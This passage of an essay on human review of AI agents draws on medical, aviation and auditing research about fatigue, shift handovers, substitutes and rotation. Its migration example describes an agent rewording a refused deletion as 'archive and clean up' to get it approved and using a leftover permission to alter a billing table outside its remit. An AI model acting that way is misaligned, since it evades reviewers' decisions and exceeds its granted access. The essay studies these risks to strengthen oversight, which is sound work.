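People who work nights are not a random sample either. Aquino and colleagues report that people naturally more alert in the evening adapt better to night work, and that tolerance for changes in sleep declines with age. In a survey they cite, two-thirds of the radiologists who had left after-hours jobs did so within three years. Those who remain are probably the ones who cope best. This might help explain another result they describe, in which pediatric radiologists had their lowest rate of recorded errors between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., even though they also read the most scans per hour then. A company that moves its daytime reviewers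 to nights should not expect them to do as well as people who have chosen night work for years.

### Trials of shorter shifts

Experiments with doctors' schedules avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who works which hours. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (2004), Christopher Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for first-year doctors at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, the doctors regularly worked 24 hours or more at a stretch, while the new one limited shifts to about 16 hours and cut the working week by about 20 hours. Observers followed the doctors and recorded 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the new one.

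A larger trial, ROSTERS, had the opposite result. Landrigan and colleagues published it in 2020 as *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*. Six American children's intensive care units switched between a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts of at most 16 hours. Doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days with the shorter shifts and 79 with the longer ones.

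The most likely reason is workload. In the Boston trial, four doctors covered the work that three had covered before. In ROSTERS, each doctor looked after an average of 8.8 patients on the shorter schedule, compared with 6.7 on the longer one. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the increase in errors disappeared. Doctors made more errors on the shorter schedule at three hospitals, fewer at one and about the same number at two.

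That adjustment suggests that shorter shifts would have been harmless with enough staff, but ROSTERS did not test this. The higher workload was a result of how the hospitals introduced the new schedule. Keeping the workload at 6.7 patients would have required about 31% more doctors on duty, and the hospitals that shortened shifts without them had more errors on average.

Companies that use people to oversee AI should measure reviewers' workload as well as their hours. If a company cuts shifts from 12 hours to 8 but has each reviewer approve a third more requests per hour, the haste may cause more errors than the extra rest prevents. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, which carry their own risks.

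### Inspectors and parole judges

A decline late in the working day can have causes other than lack of sleep. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in three American states. Inspectors recorded fewer violations the longer they had spent inspecting that day, after accounting for differences between inspectors and between the places they visited. They also recorded about 5% fewer when an inspection was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time.

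Fatigue could explain the decline over the day, but the effect near finishing time seems to have more to do with inspectors wanting to go home, since each violation they record means more work before they can leave. A reviewer who receives a suspicious request ten minutes before the end of a shift has the same reason to approve it. Unlike more sleep, being allowed to pass the request on without blame might remove that reason.

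The best-known study of this kind, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), reports a far larger effect but is much less trustworthy. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions default to the easiest answer, refusal.

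Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear more short ones then. His simulations showed that such planning could produce much of the decline even if the judges never got tired.

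The critics have the better case. Hunger or tiredness strong enough to cut the chance of parole from 65% to almost zero would be obvious to everyone in the courtroom. The Swedish nurses' calls allowed a much fairer comparison, and the nurses showed no drift towards a default answer. The parole study is a poor basis for a rule about breaks, but it illustrates well why the order of cases matters. An AI agent's requests don't come in random order either, since an agent may read files early in a task and deploy its changes at the end.

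### Whether AI assistance removes the effect of the hour

An AI tool does not get tired, so it might make up for a person who does. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can help doctors find adenomas. Studies of colonoscopy without AI have mixed results on whether doctors find fewer adenomas as the day goes on. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* found no decline, even in evening sessions, but cites several earlier studies that found one.

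*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined two randomised trials in Wuhan with 1,780 patients and compared the early and late parts of each half-day session. Without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 13.7% to 5.7%. With AI, it barely changed, from 23.0% to 22.1%.

In *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' first three procedures of the day with their fourth to seventh, using 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. Adenoma detection was stable without AI but fell from 49.9% to 39.9% with it, so the benefit of AI disappeared later in the day.

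The Wuhan and Montreal results conflict less than they seem to, because the Wuhan result combines different kinds of AI. One Wuhan tool marked possible polyps on the screen, as the Montreal tool did. Another monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the instrument and warned when the instrument had slipped past part of the bowel. Some patients were examined with both tools.

| Study and type of AI | Early | Late |
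|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, no AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan, marks polyps | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Wuhan, monitors the examination | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Wuhan, both tools | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| Montreal, no AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, marks polyps | 49.9% | 39.9% |

When the AI only marked polyps, detection fell by about 10 percentage points in both cities. The fall in Wuhan was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), because that group had only 268 patients. Detection stayed steady where the AI also monitored how the doctor performed the examination. That makes sense if tired doctors hurry, because the AI can only mark polyps that appear on the screen.

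Results in the groups without AI still differ between the trials. The Wuhan doctors in one of the trials had only one to three years of experience, and detection without AI was very low, so there was more room for AI to help. Their figure of 5.7% for late in a session is also based on just 15 patients with an adenoma. Most patients in Wuhan came for screening, but the share who came for diagnosis was higher late in a session (37%) than early (27%). Lu and colleagues adjusted for this, but they had not randomly assigned patients to a time of day.

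Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors in Montreal grew tired of the alerts and stopped responding to them. Their study was a secondary analysis of colonoscopies in everyday practice, and the doctors may have used AI on different kinds of patients early and late. The change in detection was 11.5 points less favourable with AI than without it, but a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a range from 24 points less favourable to about no difference, so chance could explain the result.

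Some independent evidence supports the idea of alert fatigue. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* covered about 3,000 patients and tested two tools that spotted polyps equally well but differed in how often they raised false alarms. Only the tool with fewer false alarms clearly improved detection. This fits with doctors ignoring a tool that interrupts them too often, though it does not show that they ignore it more as the day goes on.

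Two other trials found neither pattern. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, had four Danish centres alternate every two weeks between using and not using an AI tool that marks polyps. With AI, the detection rate was 57.7% before noon and 61.9% after. Without AI, it was 46.7% before noon and 46.3% after. The hour of the day is only a rough measure of fatigue, because a doctor may start work at noon. Vilkoite, Tolmanis and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, found no significant differences in a trial in Riga, but the trial included only 400 colonoscopies and two doctors, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

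To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to an early or late place in the same doctor's list, and also to colonoscopy with or without AI. They should test polyp marking and monitoring separately, and record each alert and whether the doctor responded. If alert fatigue is the cause, doctors should respond to a smaller share of correct alerts later in the day. If they are hurrying, the tool should have fewer polyps to mark as the day goes on. Detecting a 10-point difference between the time trends with and without AI would take about 3,100 colonoscopies for each type of tool, nearly twice the size of either study, assuming detection rates near 45% and the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect.

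Both kinds of tool have a counterpart in AI oversight. A warning label on a suspicious command is like polyp marking, and it works only if a tired reviewer still pays attention to it. A screen that detects when someone has approved ten requests in ten seconds and slows them down is more like the monitoring tool. The Wuhan results are a reason to try the second approach, but those doctors worked between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., when the body clock still promotes wakefulness.

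## Handing over from one reviewer to the next

When shifts end before reviewers are exhausted, someone else has to take over reviewing whatever the AI agent has not finished. Responsibility passes to the next reviewer at a fixed time, but the information they need may never reach them. Bykov believes this happened to Norway's warning about its rocket in 1995.

### What the next reviewer needs to know

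The incoming reviewer needs to know what the agent is doing, what permissions it has, and which actions are waiting for a decision. These facts are usually on the screen or in a log. The incoming reviewer also needs to know what doubts the outgoing reviewer had and why she made the decisions she did. This information is the easiest to lose because often only the outgoing reviewer knows it.

Doubts are worth passing on even when they were too weak to act on. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks contain a serious fault, and a certain kind of odd behaviour is five times as common in faulty tasks as in sound ones. A reviewer who sees it once should put the chance of a fault at about 9%, and may reasonably let the agent continue. If an unrelated sign of the same strength appears after the shift change, the chance rises to about 34%:

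odds of a fault = 2/98 × 5 × 5 ≈ 0.51, or a chance of 34%

But a new reviewer who has not heard about the first sign will also arrive at 9% and let the agent continue. The fault will then get through even though both reviewers judged correctly from what they knew.

Handovers often leave out even basic information. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* reports an audit at a hospital in Sudan, where doctors initially said how ill the patient was in only 8 of 37 handovers and summarized the case in 4. After training and checklists, they said how ill the patient was in more than two-thirds of handovers.

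When a task lasts several shifts, the losses from each handover add up. If each reviewer tells the next one 80% of what they know, the fourth reviewer hears only about half of what the first one knew (0.8³). A written log avoids most of this loss because the fourth reviewer can read the first one's notes.

A handover can also improve oversight. A rested colleague may question an assumption that the outgoing reviewer stopped noticing hours ago. The Becker's ASC article *Anesthesia care handover during surgery linked to worse outcomes* quotes doctors who call a well-run handover "a chance to correct errors". The outgoing reviewer should probably describe what she saw before giving her conclusion, because a colleague who first hears that the agent is doing fine may be reluctant to disagree, just as the Greek teachers stayed close to the grade that someone else had proposed.

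### Operations in which the anaesthetist changes

Nobody appears to have measured how handovers affect the oversight of AI agents. Many studies have looked at handovers between anaesthetists, who keep patients unconscious and stable during surgery. Like reviewers, they watch for hours and step in when something goes wrong, although they also treat the patient themselves. If an anaesthetist's shift ends during a long operation, a colleague takes over.

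Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that patients whose anaesthetist changed during surgery had 1.44 times the risk of death or serious complications. But of the 14 studies in the review, 13 looked back at hospital records and only one was a randomised trial. Their results also varied far more than chance would explain (I² = 97.6%).

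The 1.44 is probably too high even as a summary of those studies. It combines eight of them, and Zou and colleagues describe it as adjusted for differences between patients. But in their table, six of the eight adjusted ratios lie between 0.89 and 1.09, and the seventh is 1.44. The eighth study, from Canada, has separate ratios for death (1.45), complications (1.25) and readmission (1.18). Even using the highest of these, a simple average of the eight studies is only about 1.1. This average is rough, because some ratios measure the effect of each additional handover and others the effect of any handover, but the most likely explanation is still that the 1.44 was calculated from unadjusted results.

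Adjustment matters because long operations are more likely to run past a shift change and more likely to end in complications. Suppose a hospital performs 1,000 short operations, with complications in 10%, and 1,000 long ones, with complications in 30%. The anaesthetist changes in 50 of the short operations and 400 of the long ones, and the change itself does no harm.

| | Operations | With complications | Rate |
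|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetist changed | 450 | 125 | 28% |
| Same anaesthetist throughout | 1,550 | 275 | 18% |

Patients with a handover appear to have almost 1.6 times the risk, though the handovers did nothing to them.

Much the same thing seems to have happened at two hospitals in Atlanta. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, analysed 12,111 operations. Those in which the senior anaesthetist changed lasted 246 minutes on average, compared with 131 for the rest. The odds of a complication were 1.58 times as high after a handover. Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and general health lowered this only to 1.51. When the researchers also adjusted for the operation's length, complexity and timing, it fell to 1.05 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.19).

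Liu, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, studied 700 elderly patients at two Beijing hospitals where day-shift anaesthetists finished at 4 p.m. and handed over any operation still in progress. Delirium followed 22.5% of the operations with a handover and 14.7% of those without. The operations with a handover were also longer, with a median of 312 minutes compared with 189. The difference in delirium barely remained after the researchers adjusted for several risk factors. They did not adjust for the length of the operation because it did not predict delirium by itself.

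Larger studies that adjusted for more factors still found a difference. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* (Sun, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined 102,156 heart operations in Ontario. Within 30 days, 6.9% of patients with a handover died, compared with 2.2% of those without. But 15% of the operations with a handover were emergencies, compared with 5% of the others, and they were nearly twice as likely to last five hours or more. After the researchers weighted the data to make the groups comparable, the death rates were 4.2% with a handover and 2.2% without.

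The adjustment therefore removed more than half of the gap. The rest could be harm from handovers, or it could come from things the records don't contain, such as a surgeon running into unexpected trouble. Adjusting for the length of the operation can also hide some of the harm, because a poor handover can cause a complication that makes the operation longer. More records of the same kind can't settle how much harm handovers cause.

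### A trial that assigned handovers at random

Melanie Meersch-Dini, an anaesthetist at University Hospital Münster, led the one randomised trial in the review, *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022). Researchers at 12 German hospitals enrolled 1,817 patients, nearly all with severe illnesses, who were due to have major surgery of at least two hours. They randomly assigned each patient to a complete change of anaesthetist during the operation or to no change, so difficult operations were equally likely in both groups.

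The trial found no harm. Within 30 days, 268 of 891 patients in the handover group had died, returned to hospital or suffered a serious complication, compared with 284 of 881 in the other group. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.10. The meta-analysis's ratio of 1.44 is well outside that interval. But two large American studies in the review found ratios of 1.08 and 1.09, and the trial cannot rule out harm of that size.

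It also tested handovers under fairly good conditions. Rethinking Clinical Trials, which summarises a talk by Meersch-Dini, notes that the trial left out operations at night and at weekends. The hospitals had no standard handover protocol, but the researchers told staff what information to pass on. A supervising anaesthetist was responsible for three or four operating theatres, so the supervisor may already have known the patient when the anaesthetist in the room changed. A reviewer who takes over reviewing an AI agent at midnight may have no such colleague to ask.

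The conditions may also have limited the benefits of a handover. Half of the handovers took place within 144 minutes of the start of the anaesthetic, when the outgoing anaesthetist was probably not very tired. The trial therefore shows that a planned daytime handover need not do much harm, but not whether a fresh reviewer is better than an exhausted one who knows the case.

A short break might combine rest with continuity, because the first person comes back. *Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2016) covered 140,754 operations in Tennessee. Each additional handover was not significantly associated with the odds of death or serious complications (odds ratio 0.957, interval 0.895 to 1.022). Zou and colleagues list the study's result for breaks, which were associated with odds about 7% lower (odds ratio 0.933, interval 0.890 to 0.977).

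Breaks may protect patients because the anaesthetist rests, a colleague takes a fresh look, and the person who knows the history returns. Breaks may also be more common in operations that are going well, since anaesthetists are unlikely to take one while a patient is in trouble. That is the reverse of the problem with long operations, and again only random assignment would settle whether breaks help. The result is at least a good reason not to treat every change of person as a danger.

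### I-PASS, a standard form for handovers

If handovers vary in quality, improving them should reduce errors. The best-known attempt is I-PASS, a method that doctors developed for shift changes on hospital wards. The name stands for the five parts of a handover:

- **I**llness severity, or how closely the patient needs watching.
- **P**atient summary, including what has happened so far and the current plan.
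- **A**ction list, with the tasks that the next doctor has to do.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might go wrong and what to do if it does.
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

Amy Starmer and her colleagues tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the method, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Trainee doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

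| Per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm not due to an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Spoken handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no control hospitals, so something else may have improved during the same year. That is less likely because harm that a better handover could not have prevented barely changed, and handovers improved at every hospital. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS had started, but the doctors who classified the incidents did not.

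I-PASS probably reduced errors, but 23% may be a high estimate. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all nine. One hospital's error rate fell by almost half, and without that hospital the overall reduction is about 17%. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining a patient fell from 43 to none, which seems more than a better handover could achieve. Medication errors, the largest category, hardly changed. The hospitals also introduced the form, the training and the feedback together, so we can't tell from the study how much the form would do alone.

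Later work covered more hospitals but measured harm less well. Starmer, Spector and O'Toole (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, followed the method's introduction at 32 hospitals. After the method was introduced, the share of handovers containing all five parts rose from 20% to 66% for spoken handovers and from 10% to 74% for written ones. The share in which the receiver summarised the case properly rose from 31% to 83%.

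Trainee doctors in that study also reported about 47% fewer harmful events due to handovers. But this result comes from their own reports in a survey that 58.6% of them answered, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Someone who has just learned a new method may be inclined to think it works, so this figure is weaker evidence than the smaller reduction in the first study.

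Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 written handovers and found that eight of nine elements had improved 18 months after the I-PASS intervention. Readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. Those outcomes depend on much more than handovers, so a small benefit would be hard to detect.

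It is also hard to keep people using the method. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* points out that it is less clear whether experienced doctors will stick to I-PASS. A company with experienced reviewers would therefore be wise to build the form into the software they already use and check whether they fill it in.

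### An agent's task that runs past a shift change

Suppose an agent needs all night to move a company's customer records to a new system. Ana, from the earlier examples, is on duty until 10 p.m., when her more lenient colleague Carla takes over.

At 9:10 the agent asks to delete 300 records as duplicates. Ana opens a few, sees that some of the supposed duplicates have different billing addresses, and refuses. She writes to the accounts department to ask whether the records belong to the same customers. At 9:40 the agent needs to correct the invoice table in the live billing system. Ana gives it permission to change billing data and plans to withdraw the permission when the correction is finished, at about 10:30. At 10:00 she tells Carla that the move is going well and goes home.

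At 11:15 the agent asks to "archive and clean up" the same 300 records. Carla approves the request because it looks like ordinary tidying. At 1 a.m. the agent changes a second billing table, which Ana never meant to include. The agent still has the permission, so Carla receives no request, and even a perfect reviewer in her place could not have refused the change.

Carla's usual catch rate is 50%. If the agent repeats requests that Ana rightly refused, and Carla judges them without knowing about the refusals, she will let about half of them through. She may do somewhat better if the faults Ana catches tend to be obvious. One of the software practitioners interviewed about permission decisions found that agents do try again after a refusal.

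Carla needs to know why Ana refused the request. In the example of 1,000 actions, 49 of Ana's 64 refusals were false alarms, so Carla would block a lot of sound work if she upheld every refusal without knowing the reason. If she knows about the billing addresses, she can check them herself or wait for the accounts department, and overrule Ana if the records turn out to be duplicates.

A written handover based on I-PASS could prevent both mistakes. I-PASS has no separate place for doubts, so the version below adds one.

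| Part | What Ana writes |
|---|---|
| Severity | Watch closely. The agent can currently change live billing data. |
| Summary | The agent is moving customer records and is about 70% done. At 9:10 I refused to let it delete 300 "duplicates" because some have different billing addresses. At 9:40 I let it change billing data, but only to correct the invoice table. |
| Open doubts | The last batch finished in half the usual time. I don't know why and have not checked it. |
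| Action list | Withdraw the billing permission when the correction is done, by 10:45 at the latest. Look for the reply from accounts about the duplicates. |
| What might happen | The agent may ask to remove the same records in different words. Refuse unless accounts has confirmed that they are duplicates. If it changes any other billing table, pause it and call the database engineer on duty. |
| Read-back | Carla repeats the refusal, the permission and its end time, and checks that she is able to withdraw the permission. |

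Software can fill in some of this, including the list of refusals and the permissions still in force, but Ana has to record her reasons herself. The best time to do so is when she refuses a request, because a one-line reason takes a few seconds then and she may have forgotten it by the end of a long shift. The agent shouldn't be the only source of the summary, because if it called the deletion routine tidying in its request, it may do so again in its report to Carla.

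The billing permission would be safer still if it expired automatically at 10:45, since Carla could then forget about it without harm. To extend it, she would have to ask what it was for.

Reviewers who oversee many agents can't discuss each one at this length. Doctors in the first I-PASS study took two and a half minutes per patient, and at that rate handing over 20 agents would take 50 minutes. Ana should start with the agents that have risky permissions or unresolved doubts, and one written line each may be enough for the rest. Requests will keep arriving during the handover, so she and Carla also have to agree on who answers them. The simplest rule is that Ana remains responsible for an agent until Carla has read back the main points.

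An organisation can use a seeded test to measure how well its handovers work. It takes a harmful request that one reviewer has correctly refused, makes sure the action can't run, and presents the request again in different words after the shift change. If the next reviewers approve these requests much more often than reviewers who see them twice in the same shift, the reasons for refusals are probably getting lost at the handover.

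## Substitutes, new pairings and rotation

Carla can learn what happened on Ana's shift from a written handover, but she can't get experience from it. She may be standing in for someone who knows the agent far better, or she may never have worked with Ana. The company may have moved her to this agent on purpose, hoping that a new person will notice things the last one had stopped noticing. These situations are easy to confuse, but one can occur without the others. Petrov was probably a substitute, yet he knew the warning software unusually well, and two people with long experience of the same system may never have worked together.

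### Temporary doctors in American hospitals

Hospitals fill gaps in their rosters with temporary doctors, often called locums. Daniel Blumenthal and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Treatment by Locum Tenens Internal Medicine Physicians and 30-Day Mortality*, compared locums with regular doctors using 1.8 million hospital admissions of patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. Locums treated 38,475 of these patients. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between their patients.

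| | Temporary doctors | Regular doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 8.83% | 8.70% |
| Back in hospital within 30 days | 22.80% | 23.83% |
| Average stay | 5.64 days | 5.21 days |
| Medicare Part B spending (mainly doctors' fees) | $1,836 | $1,712 |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 18 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients to 45 more. Even 45 more would be a relative increase of only about 5%, so a large average harm is very unlikely.

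The other three differences are statistically significant. Locums may have kept patients longer because they were more cautious, or because they didn't know how to arrange a discharge in an unfamiliar hospital. The extra time may also explain why fewer patients came back. A substitute reviewer who asks more questions to make up for being new would likewise have a normal catch rate and a slower queue.

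A higher death rate in a locum's first few days can have little effect on the average for the whole stay. In *Hospital patients are safe with substitute doctors* (Rapaport, 2017), Karl Bilimoria, a specialist in surgical quality at Northwestern University, says the results don't cover doctors who fill in for only a day or a week. He was wrong that Medicare requires locums to stay at least 60 days, since its billing rules generally treat 60 days as the maximum for one continuous period, but his warning is still sound. If every locum worked for 60 days and patients treated in the first three were 2 percentage points more likely to die, the average would rise by only 0.1 points (2 × 3/60), which is well inside the study's margin of error. The average may therefore not apply to a reviewer who covers a single night, since all of their work falls on the first day.

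Weatherby Healthcare's *How locum tenens physicians compare to staff physicians in quality of care* (2026) summarises two later studies. At a hospital in Toledo, patients who saw only locums stayed a day less than other patients, the reverse of the national result, with no increase in deaths or readmissions. That study covered just 1,273 admissions, so it could have missed a considerable difference in deaths. In emergency departments, locums saw 1.7 patients an hour during their first 100 shifts at a site, compared with 1.8 for regular doctors, and about as many of their patients had to return. Weatherby supplies locums to hospitals, so it has an interest in showing that they perform well, but it has no reason to exaggerate their slower start.

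The lead researcher in Toledo suggested that locums may try harder because they want the hospital to call them again. A reviewer hired by the shift would also want to be called back. But if the manager mostly notices how smoothly the work goes, the easiest way to be called back is to approve requests.

Colleagues rate locums less favourably than the death rates would suggest. In *Locum doctors in English general practices*, a 2023 survey, practices generally rated locums' care as about the same as permanent doctors' care or worse. Larger practices were more likely to say that locums were worse at following the organisation's policies and reporting incidents. These are opinions, and they differed between clinical and non-clinical staff. The complaints are mostly about not knowing how a particular practice works, and a reviewer who doesn't know whom to call about a suspicious request has the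 same weakness.

### Surgeons who do better where they operate most

Comparing locums with regular doctors means comparing different people. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano avoided this in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006) by studying 38,577 operations by 203 heart surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Many of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. The more operations a surgeon had recently done at a hospital, the less likely their patients there were to die, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Recent operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement.

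So part of what looks like a surgeon's personal skill seems to depend on the hospital, probably on the staff, equipment and routines the surgeon knows there. If practice built only general skill, operations at other hospitals should have helped as much as operations at the same one. Some of the link between practice at a hospital and results there could have the opposite cause, since good results may bring a surgeon more work at that hospital.

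This fits the result for locums if time matters. A general doctor on a ward usually has hours or days to look something up or ask a nurse, while a surgeon has to coordinate with a team within seconds. A reviewer with two minutes to answer an agent's request is more like the surgeon. I expect substitutes to do worst under that time pressure, and to come much closer to regular reviewers when a request can wait until morning.

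### Accidents on a crew's first day together

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the pilots' actions. The captain and first officer were on their first day flying together in 11 of the 15 accidents for which this was known, and on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 for which that was known.

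Those numbers sound alarming, but they don't show that new pairings are dangerous. If airlines changed crews every day, every accident would happen on a crew's first day together. The missing figure is the base rate, meaning how often ordinary flights have a new crew. NTSB had no such figure for the years of the accidents, so it asked four airlines how long pairings lasted in one month of 1993 and estimated

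share of flights that are a crew's first together = 1 / average number of flights per pairing

and did the same for days. By this estimate, between 2.8% and 10.5% of flights were a crew's first together. For days, only two airlines had data, and the shares were 6.8% and 30.3%.

Even at the highest of these base rates, chance alone would produce 11 or more first days in 15 accidents, or 7 or more first flights in 16, less than once in a thousand tries. The size of the added risk is far less certain. An accident was about 6 times as likely on a first day as on a later one if 30.3% of days are first days, and about 38 times as likely if 6.8% are.

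The gaps in the records are a bigger problem than the small numbers. For 22 of the 37 accidents, nobody knows whether it was the crew's first day together. Investigators may have been more likely to note how long two pilots had flown together when it was their first day. If all 22 of those crews had flown together before that day, the share on their first day would be 11 of 37, or 30%, the same as the base rate at the small passenger airline. The share on their first flight would be 19%, still above all four airlines' estimates, but by much less.

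The same review shows how a base rate can change what a count suggests. Of 32 first officers, 17 were in their first year in that position at the airline, which could suggest that inexperience was a factor. The NTSB compared the accident first officers' flying hours with those of 1,649 others working on one day in 1993. The accident group had less experience than first officers at one major airline and about as much as those at another, and the NTSB drew no conclusion.

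In *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues studied 50 accidents between 1991 and 2010, comparing those that pilots helped to cause with the rest. If unfamiliar crews make more mistakes, new pairings should be more common in the first group. Overall, 25 of 46 accidents happened on the first day of a pairing. The share barely differed between the two groups, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.92).

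That comparison included at most 16 accidents in which investigators had not cited the pilots, so it could have missed a large difference. A new crew might also cope worse with a mechanical failure, which would put more new crews in both groups. Boss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that less familiar crews had higher accident rates, though they lacked the data on ordinary flights needed to calculate a rate. They also write that 54% of accidents happened during a crew's first pairing together, but their own count is 11 of 24, or 46%.

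I think it's more likely than not that new crews had more accidents, but I wouldn't rely on any estimate of how many more. The review's findings about monitoring are firmer and more relevant to AI oversight. One pilot flies while the other watches for mistakes, and in 31 of the 37 accidents someone failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) explains why this is hard for a first officer. When a captain fails to abandon a bad approach, the first officer has no clear signal of when to object, and objecting may sound like a challenge to the captain's authority. A first officer who met the captain that morning and doesn't know how he takes criticism may well wait longer to speak.

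### Tired crews that flew better

NASA had found an effect of familiarity by accident a few years earlier. *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986) was a study of how much fatigue harms pilots. Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a realistic simulated trip with an unexpected mechanical fault. Half flew it two or three hours after finishing three busy days of short flights, and the others flew it after at least three days off duty.

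The crews coming off duty were more tired, as expected, but an expert observer generally rated their flying as significantly better than the rested crews'. They also talked to each other more. Most of them had just spent three days working together, while most of the rested crews had not flown together recently. According to Michael Schrage's book *Serious Play*, quoted on the blog Isegoria, the researchers reanalysed the results and found that whether a crew had recently flown together mattered far more than whether it was tired. The NTSB's account of the same comparison reports that the familiar crews made fewer serious errors.

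If all ten tired crews had flown together and none of the rested crews had, the reanalysis could not have separated the effects of familiarity from those of tiredness. It therefore depended on exceptions to that pattern, and with only 20 crews in total, there can't have been many. The researchers also regrouped the crews after seeing a result that surprised them, and the tired pilots had the further advantage of three days' recent practice. The experiment is decent evidence that working together for a few days can make up for moderate tiredness, but not that tiredness is harmless.

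More familiarity isn't always better, though. Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, tested 17 US Air Force tanker crews in a simulator with an in-flight emergency. Nine were fixed crews, which the Air Force keeps together indefinitely, and eight were teamed for a short time. The fixed crews made more minor errors (4.4 per mission compared with 2.6), but the groups didn't differ in major errors. Barker and colleagues suggest that performance may decline when people know each other too well.

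The two experiments' findings could both be right if most of the benefit comes in the first few days and carelessness sets in over months. But two simulator studies with 37 crews between them, flying different aircraft on different missions, are not enough to establish this.

### Inspectors and auditors who come back

Rotation brings in someone who knows the place less well but may look at it more carefully. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits that checked factories supplying large companies for problems such as unsafe buildings and excessive working hours. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the same factory before. Teams with less experience or less training also reported fewer.

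Both findings matter for AI oversight because they separate experience of the job from experience of the site. A company that rotates its reviewers wants people who have reviewed many agents, but none of them too many times. But the audits can't show whether the returning auditors had become lenient. Some may have learned that an apparent violation was harmless, in which case the newcomers' longer lists contained more false alarms. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what was wrong in each factory.

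Financial auditing has more evidence on the drawbacks of rotation. Italy has long required listed companies to change their audit firm after nine years. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Mara Cameran and three colleagues found that a new firm spent about 17% more hours than normal on its first year's audit, presumably learning how the client worked. Even so, the quality of the audited earnings, which they judged from accounting measures, was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

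American rules require the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, but the audit firm can stay. Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans examined these changes in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017). New partners didn't reduce the frequency of misstatements in the accounts, but companies discovered and announced more corrections to earlier accounts after a change. The new partners seem to have helped find errors that their predecessors had let through.

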